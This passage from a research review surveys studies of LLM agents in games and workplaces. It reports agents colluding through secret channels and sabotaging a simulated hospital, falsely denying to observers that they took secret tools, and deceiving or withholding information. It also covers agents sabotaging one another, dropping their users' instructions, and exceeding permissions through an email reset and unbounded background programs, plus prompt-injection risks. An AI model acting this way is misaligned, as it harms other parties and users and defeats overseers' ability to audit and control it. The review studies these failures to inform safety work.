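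In the study's other settings, where one agent needed an overseer's approval, all three kinds of influence raised approval rates, and deception raised them the most. In every setting, the influencing agents were instructed to influence others, so the experiments measure how well models can do this, not how often they would try. The kinds of influence also overlapped, since agents told to persuade without fabricating sometimes made false claims.

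### An "alliance bank"

An agent can mislead another without saying anything false. The blog post *So Long Sucker* (2026) is named after a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players compete with chips, and winning eventually requires betraying an ally. The post describes 162 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B.

Gemini repeatedly offered to hold its allies' chips in an "alliance bank" and return them later, then declared the bank closed. Allies who accepted had authorised Gemini to manage their chips, but unlike a mediator with an enforced plan, Gemini was not bound to return them. According to the post, Gemini often omitted information and used official-sounding language instead of making false statements.

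The experiment is better as an illustration than as a measurement. Gemini won 90% of the longer games, but its opponents were weak. A reader who tried the game found that Kimi lost track of who held which chips, and the post's author agreed. So "You're hallucinating", which the post counts among Gemini's manipulative phrases, may sometimes have been true.

Another reader objected that a game can require betrayal without requiring deception. Players could openly offer deals such as "if you do this, I will betray you with a certain probability", and skilled players might learn to be honest early and ignore all promises near the end. In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, the bank never appeared, and the players agreed to take turns instead.

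### Consenting to a secret advantage

Agents that collude can give each other valid consent. Zeng and Rudzicz studied this with the permission rule described earlier, in which a secret tool switches on only if an agent accepts it and its chosen partner agrees. The two tools were a private message channel and a series of strategic hints that only the pair would see. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carried no penalty.

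Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The offer presented the tool as coming from the game's designer, so an agent might have thought accepting was within the rules. But when Zeng and Rudzicz removed this detail, eight of the ten still accepted the channel at least 96% of the time, and all ten accepted the hints every time.

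The instruction to maximise points explains some of the acceptance. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, behaved the same with or without the instruction.

Partners blocked many alliances by refusing to join. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but the channel switched on only 30% of the time and the hints only 3%. For the hints, it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always declined. Other players can't rely on this protection, because an agent that learns who refuses can invite someone else.

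### Refusing the word "unfair"

The two refusals depended on the wording. Zeng and Rudzicz wrote a neutral version of the offer that still described the tool as private and exclusive to the pair, but did not call it unfair or mention gaining an edge over others. They later tested four newer models on both versions in one of the games. The table shows how often each model accepted.

| | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
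|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The newer models were more likely than most of the older ones to refuse an offer described as unfair. But all four accepted the channel every time it was described neutrally, and someone recruiting colluders has no reason to mention that it is unfair.

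In the test with fair tools described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even those. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered both models harmless tools in neutral language, to check whether such language made them accept any tool. The models accepted these at most 37% of the time, less often than they accepted the secret tools.

Accepting the neutral offer is not clearly wrong. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout, but a model told only about a private channel has less reason to refuse, and private talks are normal in many games. The result does show that the models either did not work out how a private advantage would affect the other players, or did and accepted anyway.

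Some of the newer models also denied accepting secret tools. The researchers took 114 cases in which a model had accepted one, continued each case under four conditions, and asked the model whether it had accepted. Models falsely answered no in 72 of the 456 continuations, and in 65 of those they kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the model had been told that the observer would see only its report and not the record of its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it then, but it often denied accepting fair tools too, so it was not specifically hiding collusion. Claude Opus 5 never denied it. An auditor who wants to know what agents have consented to should therefore check the system's records.

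### What the alliances did to other players

Zeng and Rudzicz count an alliance as collusion if its members earn more, and the other players earn less, than they would without the tool. They tested for such collusion with four small open-weight models in two games.

In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. Players score points for events such as winning challenges, emptying their hand unchallenged and surviving.

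Once a pair had the private channel, its members challenged 31% of the time instead of 98%. About 80% of their messages revealed their cards, and 74% included a promise not to challenge each other. Their scores rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other players' scores fell from 3.9 to 3.1. The pair gained far more than the others lost, because a player can score by getting rid of cards unchallenged without taking points from anyone.

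To measure inequality across all players, Zeng and Rudzicz used

E = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |W_i − W_j| / (2n Σ_i W_i),

where W_i is player i's total score and n is the number of players. If everyone has the same score, E is 1. If two players have 30 points and two have 10, it is 0.75.

| | No tool | Private channel | Secret hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liar's Bar** | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| **Cleanup** | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

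In Liar's Bar, the players who would form the alliance were ahead from the start, so scores were unequal even without a tool. The effect of an alliance is clearer in Cleanup. In this version of the game of apples and river pollution, players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. After an alliance formed, the other players almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others, and their total scores hardly grew, while the allies kept collecting apples.

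Agents' behavior with the channel is better evidence of collusion than their behavior with the hints. In Liar's Bar, the hints told agents not to challenge their partner, so an agent that complied was only following advice. Agents using the channel agreed among themselves not to challenge each other.

### Coalitions inside a team

Players in Liar's Bar are rivals, so an alliance has an obvious benefit. The agents in the teams that Nakamura and colleagues studied share a goal. A coalition within such a team counts as colluding if its actions lower the team's result by at least a set amount compared with normal operation.

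In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They tested each of 19 models in ten matched pairs of runs, one with the channel and one without. A language-model judge rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the channel raised this rating by an average of 0.51 points.

The agents' actions changed much less. Coalition advantage, the measure of whether a coalition did better than outsiders, rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a private channel reliably leads to collusive talk but not to collusive action. The channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, so the collusive talk may not be due to secrecy.

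A larger test of GPT-4.1 Mini, with 50 pairs of runs, did find a significant increase in coalition advantage. But the researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

When the researchers told coalitions to pursue their own interests, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. The harm a coalition could do depended on its members. In a simulated hospital, department agents schedule patients, and a provisioner distributes shared supplies such as anaesthetics. Coalitions that included the provisioner and were told to sabotage the hospital, regardless of the harm to themselves, reduced its result by 16% to 30% of the possible range, compared with 4% to 9% in normal operation. Coalitions of department agents, which had fewer ways to do damage, reduced the result by 13% to 20% with GPT models and by only 7% with Kimi K2.

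Coalitions that included the provisioner and sought to benefit themselves usually did so without visible loss to the hospital. Monitoring only the team's total result would not have detected them.

Nakamura and colleagues also had several agents repeat the same lie, for example that a colleague was away all week. Belief in the lie grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the team's overall schedule suffered less. Checking the claims against shared records significantly reduced the effect, as did auditing the private channel in the collusion tests.

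### When one voter wants no agreement

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose secret goal is to have everyone refuse a deal, whereas the manipulators discussed so far sought agreement. In its framework, TASMAN, five parties negotiate a project with five issues, such as its budget and location. Each issue has four options, which gives 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing a deal, and the others vote. A proposal passes with four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. If nothing passes within 15 rounds, the negotiation fails.

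Each party privately scores the options and has a minimum score it should accept. One party is an adversary that tries to prevent any deal while pretending to bargain normally. Every negotiation has 7 to 10 deals that satisfy all four honest parties, who could pass any of them without the adversary.

The same parties meet in 20 negotiations about different projects. They don't keep the transcripts, but each party can carry over a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party. All scores start at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of updating them:

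- **Beta reputation system:** the agent counts the good and bad things another party did, and a formula turns the counts into a score. With p good and n bad observations, trust is (p + 1)/(p + n + 2). Three good and one bad give 4/6, or 0.67. Older observations count for less.
- **Rubric:** the agent rates each party on five set measures, such as how often it cast a deciding vote against a deal. The new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest rating.
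- **Free-form:** the agent chooses its own criteria and then updates the score in the same way as with the rubric. Agents mostly looked at whether a party was consistent and willing to compromise.

All three methods worked well. An agent identifies the adversary if it trusts the adversary less than it trusts any honest party. In the main experiments, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, agents did so in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. Over all 20 negotiations, Gemini did best with the free-form method (98%) and worst with the rubric (74% to 77%), while Grok did best with the rubric (96% to 97%) and worst with the free-form method (75% to 89%). Both models scored at least 89.5% with the beta reputation system.

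Yet giving agents these trust scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. In a group with two hard bargainers, who hold out for more than their minimum, Gemini agents agreed in 47% of negotiations without the scores and in 47% to 53% with them. Grok agents agreed in 41.5% without the scores and in 41% to 46.5% with them.

The voting rule helps explain why. A deal can pass with one rejection, but the adversary normally rejects it, so every honest party must then accept. Suppose an honest party proposes a deal and each other honest party accepts it with 60% probability. If all four voters are honest, the chance that at least three accept is 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴, or 48%. If one is an adversary that always refuses, the other three must all accept, and the chance falls to 0.6³, or 22%. Knowing who the adversary is does not change these odds unless the honest parties vote differently.

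In about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores, and in up to 48% of Grok's, at least one deal that suited every honest party failed because a single hard bargainer rejected it together with the adversary. These hard bargainers usually knew whom to distrust, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the adversary's refusal made their own vote decisive. Some concluded instead that the deal would fail however they voted. The adversary thus used ordinary hold-up, in which a player refuses a good deal to get a better one, to prevent any deal.

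Sarker and colleagues then told agents explicitly how to use trust when proposing and voting. To check whether this guidance helped agents use the scores better, rather than just producing better scores, they gave Grok agents the same scores that had formed without it. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal in a second group, which had only one hard bargainer. Without trust scores, 45.5% of that group's negotiations ended in a deal.

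| How agents formed trust | Scores only | Same scores with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Beta reputation system** | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| **Rubric** | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| **Free-form** | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The researchers call this unused potential the "trust-agreement gap", the difference between the best agreement rate a model could reach with its trust scores and the rate it does reach. The table shows a gap of at least 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points for Grok. Guidance alone may account for some of this, since agents with guidance and random scores agreed 55.5% of the time. However, that increase could be due to chance.

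With guidance, Grok's hard bargainers more often reasoned that the adversary would keep blocking and that they should settle with the parties they trusted. In the group with two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and not statistically significant. Guidance made little difference to Gemini, which ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74% to 94% of the votes where its refusal decided the outcome.

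Other models hardly had this problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of negotiations without any trust scores, and almost never accepted less than its minimum. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5%, but in most of its negotiations at least one agent accepted a deal that was worse for it than no deal.

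## Do the results survive a change of wording, partner or model?

Results often don't hold when the wording, partner or model changes. Researchers have shifted a model's cooperation rate by more than 70 percentage points by rewriting its instructions without changing the game. The rate also depends on the partner and the model, so a rate measured in one setup may reflect that setup more than the agent.

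### The same game in different words

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt included a persona describing the agent's strategic attitude, written in plain, descriptive and tabular versions. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The researchers also varied how the prompt framed the game and presented earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

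| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Format of the persona** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **Framing of the game** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| **Format of the game's history** | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Only the persona had a clear effect on all four models. Several of the other differences, including Gemini's 9.0 and 13.8, could be due to chance.

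It is hard to say exactly the same thing in two ways, so part of the change might be a reasonable response to a difference in meaning. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma by 100 leaves the minimum continuation probability at (300 − 200)/(300 − 100) = 1/2 and changes no other strategic incentive.

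Their agents tried to minimise a penalty, which was 2 each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and its partner got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 ten-round games in total, using five models and pairing each model with a copy of itself.

Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, rising in some models and falling in others. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more with the instruction "You are selfish" than with "You are cooperative". At larger scales, this effect reversed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

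The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. Faulty translation may explain some of this, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward.

In *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), native speakers checked the translations into eight languages. Two copies of a small model then played each other, each using a different language. A language's margin was (wins − losses)/games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the gap in margin between a model's best and worst languages was 0.03 for Qwen3-4B, 0.25 for Gemma 4 and 0.74 for Ministral 3.

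This margin depends on which copy finished with more points, not on how much the copies cooperated. A model might win more often in a language because it defects more in that language. A player that failed to correct an invalid answer also lost immediately, so the model would lose more often in languages where it makes more formatting mistakes.

### Stories and bare payoffs

Cobben and colleagues wrote 490 of their high-stakes scenarios as prisoner's dilemmas. When models read only the story, both sides cooperated 47% of the time. When they saw only the payoffs, both sides defected 91% of the time.

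Adding the payoffs to the story had a smaller effect. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the models reached the best total outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed.

Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents payoffs without a story and told them to maximise their points, which may be one reason the agents nearly always defected without a contract. With a realistic story, more agents might cooperate from the start, so adding contracts might help less.

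The order of the options can also affect the results. In Cobben and colleagues' coordination scenarios, two agents succeed if they choose the same option without communicating. With the payoffs visible, they succeeded 85% of the time, but this rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the options. Some of the original success therefore came from picking the first option listed. The same habit could make agents seem to agree on a contract if they all see the drafts in the same order.

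Cobben and colleagues reran 13 of the models five times on a sample of scenarios, and the average score varied by only 1.6 points, so the models were not answering at random. But a model can respond consistently to one prompt and quite differently to a reworded one, so a margin of error based on repeated runs doesn't account for the effect of wording.

### Deception without compulsory announcements

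In *When Agents Lie*, agents had to announce a move in every round, and they often planned to play a different one. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents still deceive each other without a payoff table, compulsory announcements or any mention of deception.

Four GPT-5.4 agents move between four regions, gather supplies and bring them to a shared settlement. The settlement starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water, uses one of each per round, and dies if either runs out. Agents see only what happens in their own region, so they depend on each other's reports. Each round, they write a private plan, send messages if they wish, then act.

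Aligned agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive, and competitive agents had the goal of ending with the most resources. Mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one whose goal was to visit every region. Each type of group played 50 games of ten rounds. In the table, a turn is one agent's part in one round.

| | All aligned | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
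| **Deceptive messages, as a share of those the researchers could check** | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| **Turns with planned deception** | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| **Turns with unplanned deception** | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| **Share of planned deception that involved no deceptive message** | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| **Messages per agent per round** | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

More than a quarter of the messages aligned agents sent counted as deceptive, even though these agents had no reason to mislead each other. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that describes the experiment more fully, attributes most of this to confabulation. That is, agents reported supplies or events they had never seen, although their plans showed no intention of making anything up. Such reports rose from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 31–41% in the last, as supplies ran down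 and threats became more common.

The way the researchers classified messages also raises the figure. They compared each claim with what the sender had personally observed, so an agent that truthfully passed on a colleague's report about another region counted as deceptive. This may affect aligned agents most, since they talked the most.

Competitive agents planned more deception but mostly carried it out by staying silent. The researchers count silence as deception if the agent's plan shows that it intended to withhold information. Many people would not call it deceptive to keep quiet about gold that a rival is looking for.

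Among turns that included a deceptive message, the agents had planned the deception in about 8% of cases in aligned groups, 11% in mixed groups and 22% in competitive groups. These shares follow from the table. For example, planned deception with a message accounts for 24.65% × 7.1% = 1.75% of competitive agents' turns, and unplanned deception with a message accounts for another 6.15%, so the planned share is 1.75/(1.75 + 6.15) = 22%. The comparable figure was above 90% in several of the games with announcements.

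Both experiments asked for a private plan, so the planning step alone can't explain the difference. An agent that wants to mislead others has to plan a false announcement if it must announce something, but staying silent is easier if that is allowed. Shi also mentions the payoff table and the stage names ("plan", "announcement" and "action") as possible causes, but cannot separate them. The two experiments also used different models.

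A high rate of premeditation may depend on a protocol that requires agents to make promises. Private plans are still useful because they can reveal withholding even when no message is false.

### Does the model recognise the game?

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma from its training text might repeat a textbook answer instead of responding to the payoffs it is given. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested this on two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo. Ong swapped the payoffs of the two actions, so that "defect" became the cooperative choice, and recorded each model's first move in 20 runs per condition.

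When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", with or without the swap. Ong then removed the game's name but kept the words "cooperate" and "defect". After the swap, GPT-4o chose "defect" in 70% of runs when it answered directly, but in only 35% when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it recognised the prisoner's dilemma and misstated some of the swapped payoffs. When Ong called the actions X and Y, GPT-4o followed the swap in every run where it reasoned first.

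Neutral labels such as the A0 and A1 in *CoopEval* therefore help, but they do not hide a game's structure. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a test with disguised versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim, including one that turns tic-tac-toe into a game about a magic square. Models played about as well as before, and they often named the original game in their reasoning. The similar performance could mean that they worked out their moves from the new rules or that they translated the puzzle back into a game they knew.

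*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models retrieve known solutions to famous games and predicts that they will behave differently in games whose solutions are not in their training text. Testing this prediction requires a new game rather than a disguised version of an old one. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make memorised knowledge less useful by adding a player that moved at random to their tournament, which made the winning strategy hard to predict, but a model could still have used a familiar rule such as tit-for-tat.

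Contracts offer a partial test, because agents in *CoopEval* write their own payments and the payoffs after signing are unlikely to match a textbook example. But an agent could do well under most good contracts by simply choosing the action with the bonus, without comparing the bonus with what it would gain by defecting.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to search other models' reasoning for signs that they had noticed the test and changed their behaviour, and found such signs in 0.34% of cases. The search could not detect models that recognised the test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

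### Playing against copies

Many experiments pair a model with copies of itself. Two copies in the same role earn the same on average, so this design cannot show whether a model exploits other models or is easy to exploit. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the pairs reached the best outcomes 6 percentage points less often than copies did. The most cooperative models bore most of that loss.

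Wording can also have a larger effect when a model plays against a copy of itself. When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's plain persona with the descriptive one, its cooperation rate changed by an average of 27 points against four simple programs, but by 75 points against a copy. A likely reason is that both copies become quicker to defect, so each has more defections to respond to. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek.

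Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Claude agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not say how many rounds there were or whether the agents knew the number, so they may have defected because they knew the game was about to end.

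Anthropic's agents behaved alike in other tasks too. When 30 of them started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real use, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

Agents this similar can still cooperate. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Experiments with copies may therefore overstate how easily different models would collude and how suddenly their cooperation would collapse.

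An agent's beliefs about its partner can affect how it plays even if the partner stays the same. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of different models play a contribution game for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a pot that grew by 60% and was shared equally. The researchers told some agents that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

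The false name reduced contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points, depending on the model, when both agents were told to prioritise collective welfare, but raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both were told to prioritise their own payoff. A selfish agent might contribute more if it expects its copy to mirror its choices, but this doesn't explain why agents concerned with collective welfare contributed less.

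These effects nearly disappeared in a second version of the experiment. In the same two conditions, the false name changed contributions by at most 0.6 points, and no longer in the same direction for every model. For this version, Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules and the partner's name each round, and stopped asking for reasoning. They made these changes partly because Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes treated the repetition as a hint, referring in one game to "the SEVENTH reminder". Since they made all the changes together, it is unclear which one weakened the effects.

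### What an average can hide

Suppose half of one population always cooperates and the other half always defects. In another population, everyone cooperates at random half the time. Both have a cooperation rate of 50%, but refusing to sign contracts with known defectors would help only in the first.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models to examine individual players as well as the average. The models played on the same two networks as the people, a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each and an irregular network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In each round, a player chose green (cooperate) or brown (defect), and the choice applied to all its neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 each, a player who defected against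 a cooperator earned 10, and the other outcomes earned nothing.

The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the grid and used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average was closest to people's. Some of its agreement with people therefore results from this selection. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates.

| | People | Llama 4 |
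|---|---|---|
| **Grid: average cooperation** | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| **Grid: spread between players** | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| **Irregular network: average cooperation** | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| **Irregular network: spread between players** | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |

As with people, Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference to it. But on the grid, Llama 4 agents differed from one another much less than people did. People responded roughly linearly to the number of neighbours who had just cooperated, while Llama 4's response was often steeper and, on the grid after a defection, sloped in the opposite direction.

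Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random brought some results closer to people's, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's. A simulation can therefore reproduce what a group did under the game's original rules and still wrongly predict how its members would respond to new rules, such as a veto or a contract.

Averaging over models causes a similar problem. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Grok 4.20 accounted for most of the average effect of payoff size, and the average did not describe any single model well.

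### Older and newer models

The main results on contracts and mediators come from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models of that generation, and the settlement experiment used only GPT-5.4 with little reasoning. The developers of these models have since released newer ones. Repeating a study on the original models may also be impossible. Two of the 15 models that Cobben and colleagues tested, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, were no longer available when the researchers reran their scenarios.

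Anthropic's experiments suggest that behavior can change a lot between model generations. In one, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

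In some of these truces, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and let the fastest version win. The losers kept to it and abandoned their users' instructions, though the users had not consented to the agreement. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

Newer Claude models were also harder to mislead. Anthropic had an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. These trends come from one developer's models, and Affonso found no consistent trend in cooperation across several developers. Researchers would have to rerun the contract experiments to learn whether a newer model uses contracts as its predecessor did.

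### Controls for a study of consent rules

Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" on which researchers record the changes that a result has survived, so that they claim no more than they have tested. For a consent rule, how much the rule changes cooperation matters more than the cooperation rate itself, and that change needs testing under several wordings. Suppose a contract raises cooperation from 10% to 80% when agents see bare payoffs, and from 50% to 85% when they read a story. A study that used only bare payoffs would report a gain of 70 percentage points, twice the 35-point gain with the story.

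A sound study would also include the following controls:

- **An empty contract.** Agents sign a contract whose payments are zero or too small to change the best choice. If they cooperate as much as under a real contract, the incentives are not what persuaded them.
- **Altered games.** The researchers swap the payoffs of the two actions in some games, so that repeating the textbook answer leads to the wrong move. They also shuffle the options and multiply all payoffs by a constant.
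- **Varied partners.** Each model plays copies of itself, other models and programs designed to exploit anyone who signs. The researchers vary what it is told about its partner separately from who the partner is.
- **Freedom to stay silent.** Some runs have no compulsory announcement or private plan, and the researchers compare what agents knew with what they disclosed.
- **Individual results.** The researchers report each model and game separately, along with how agents respond to their partner's last move. They treat each game as one observation, because rounds in the same game affect each other. Thirty games of ten rounds are 30 observations, not 300.
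- **Reruns.** The researchers publish the exact prompts and model versions, and repeat the main comparison when a new model replaces one they tested.

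## What do the games reveal about agents at work in the real world?

Games can show how an agent responds to incentives, pressure and the terms of an agreement. However, their rules settle in advance many of the questions that cause problems in practice, such as who is making a request and whether the person approving it has the authority to do so. Most of the evidence that behaviour in a game carries over to other settings comes from other simulations.

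### The case for simple games

Most safety tests give one model one request and check the answer. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu argue that such tests miss how a model acts when the outcome also depends on others. A model may be harmless in conversation and still keep prices high when it competes with the same rival every day. In a game, researchers know every payoff and can change one payoff, role or description at a time. They can also compare the model with people, because economists and psychologists have run these games with human players for half a century.

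This makes it possible to estimate what an agent seems to value. In one common formula, player i's satisfaction with payoffs x_i and x_j is

U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0),

where α measures envy (dislike of having less than the other player) and β measures guilt (dislike of having more). Chen and colleagues report a guilt value of 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 points and leaves the other with 0, so its satisfaction is 3 − 3β. That is 0.99 for GPT-4o and 2.28 for a typical person, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4o will cooperate with a cooperator and that the person will defect. The researchers' own model is more detailed and includes a moral term for how much an agent considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

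Such predictions are useful only if the agent's choices depend on the payoffs, and GPT-4o's choices hardly did. Chen and colleagues call the model "nice but naïve". They accept that a formula can summarise almost any set of choices, so they require the formula to predict behaviour outside the games used to estimate it.

Their own evidence for this is encouraging but mixed. They trained GPT-4o on a few hundred game decisions that followed the moral term. Its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) rose from 0.22 to 0.84, but it made up facts as often as before. In a simulated market, the original model's prices drifted up to the monopoly level, while the trained version resisted stable collusion. Chen and colleagues propose that a safety certificate should cover only a stated "deployment envelope", meaning one model version with specific instructions,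 tools, tasks and powers. A change to any of these would require a new test.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* is more sceptical. It warns that models are sensitive to wording, and that a model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goal. A more capable successor might then stop cooperating, which is a particular worry with GPT-4o because it is so insensitive to payoffs. The foundation recommends measuring narrower properties across many tasks, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that have become costly, and using whole games to test predictions based on those properties. It still agrees with Chen and colleagues that games should produce predictions that could turn out wrong.

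### What a signature means outside a game

In the signing game, each agent knows who is asking, a signature covers one request, and the software carries out that request. Two sources show how much of this can fail in practice. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of agents that buy, sell and make payments. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, chat access, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make the agents fail.

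This second project's case studies show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers also let strangers talk to the agents, against the security advice for the software they used.

**Who is the agent?** A game labels every message with its sender. Online, a cryptographic signature can prove that a message comes from whoever controls a particular key, but Mao and colleagues point out that the signature does not show what the agent can do or what its operator allows. One operator can also create many identities to build a false reputation.

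**Whom does it act for?** In most games, each agent has its own score and acts for itself. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the provider of the underlying model and from non-owners, who only talk to the agent. When a non-owner's request did not look harmful, their agents usually obeyed it. One agent gave a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

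In another case, a non-owner asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. It got her confirmation, then checked with her again before going ahead. Ash followed a permission rule carefully but asked the wrong person. Its owner, who had not agreed to the reset, had to reinstall the email software.

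**What exactly did someone approve?** An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number when a non-owner asked for it directly, but disclosed it when he asked for the whole email containing it. Payments raise a similar problem, because an agent may choose the right purchase but enter the wrong amount or unit. Some payment systems record the intended result separately, so that software can check the payment against it before any money moves.

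A signer who sees one request at a time could also approve every part of a harmful plan without recognizing the plan. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar failure, in which a hacking group used Claude for a spying campaign by giving separate agents tasks that looked harmless on their own.

**Can someone forge the approval?** An attacker can steal an agent's credentials or trick the agent into using them. For example, a news article that the agent reads may contain hidden instructions to make a trade. The signature is then genuine, although neither the owner nor the agent's original reasoning called for the trade. Some protocols tie an approval to the exact content of a request, which makes the approval harder to reuse for an altered request but does not show that the agent had good reason to approve the original.

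**Can the owner withdraw permission?** A signature in the signing game expires with the round, whereas real permissions can last for months. Mao and colleagues describe proposed standards with spending limits and ways to revoke an agent's authority. An owner may still revoke authority too late to stop an irreversible payment, and an agent may act on an old permission stored in its memory. When a researcher casually asked the agent Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs on the owner's server with no set end and announced that the setup was complete.

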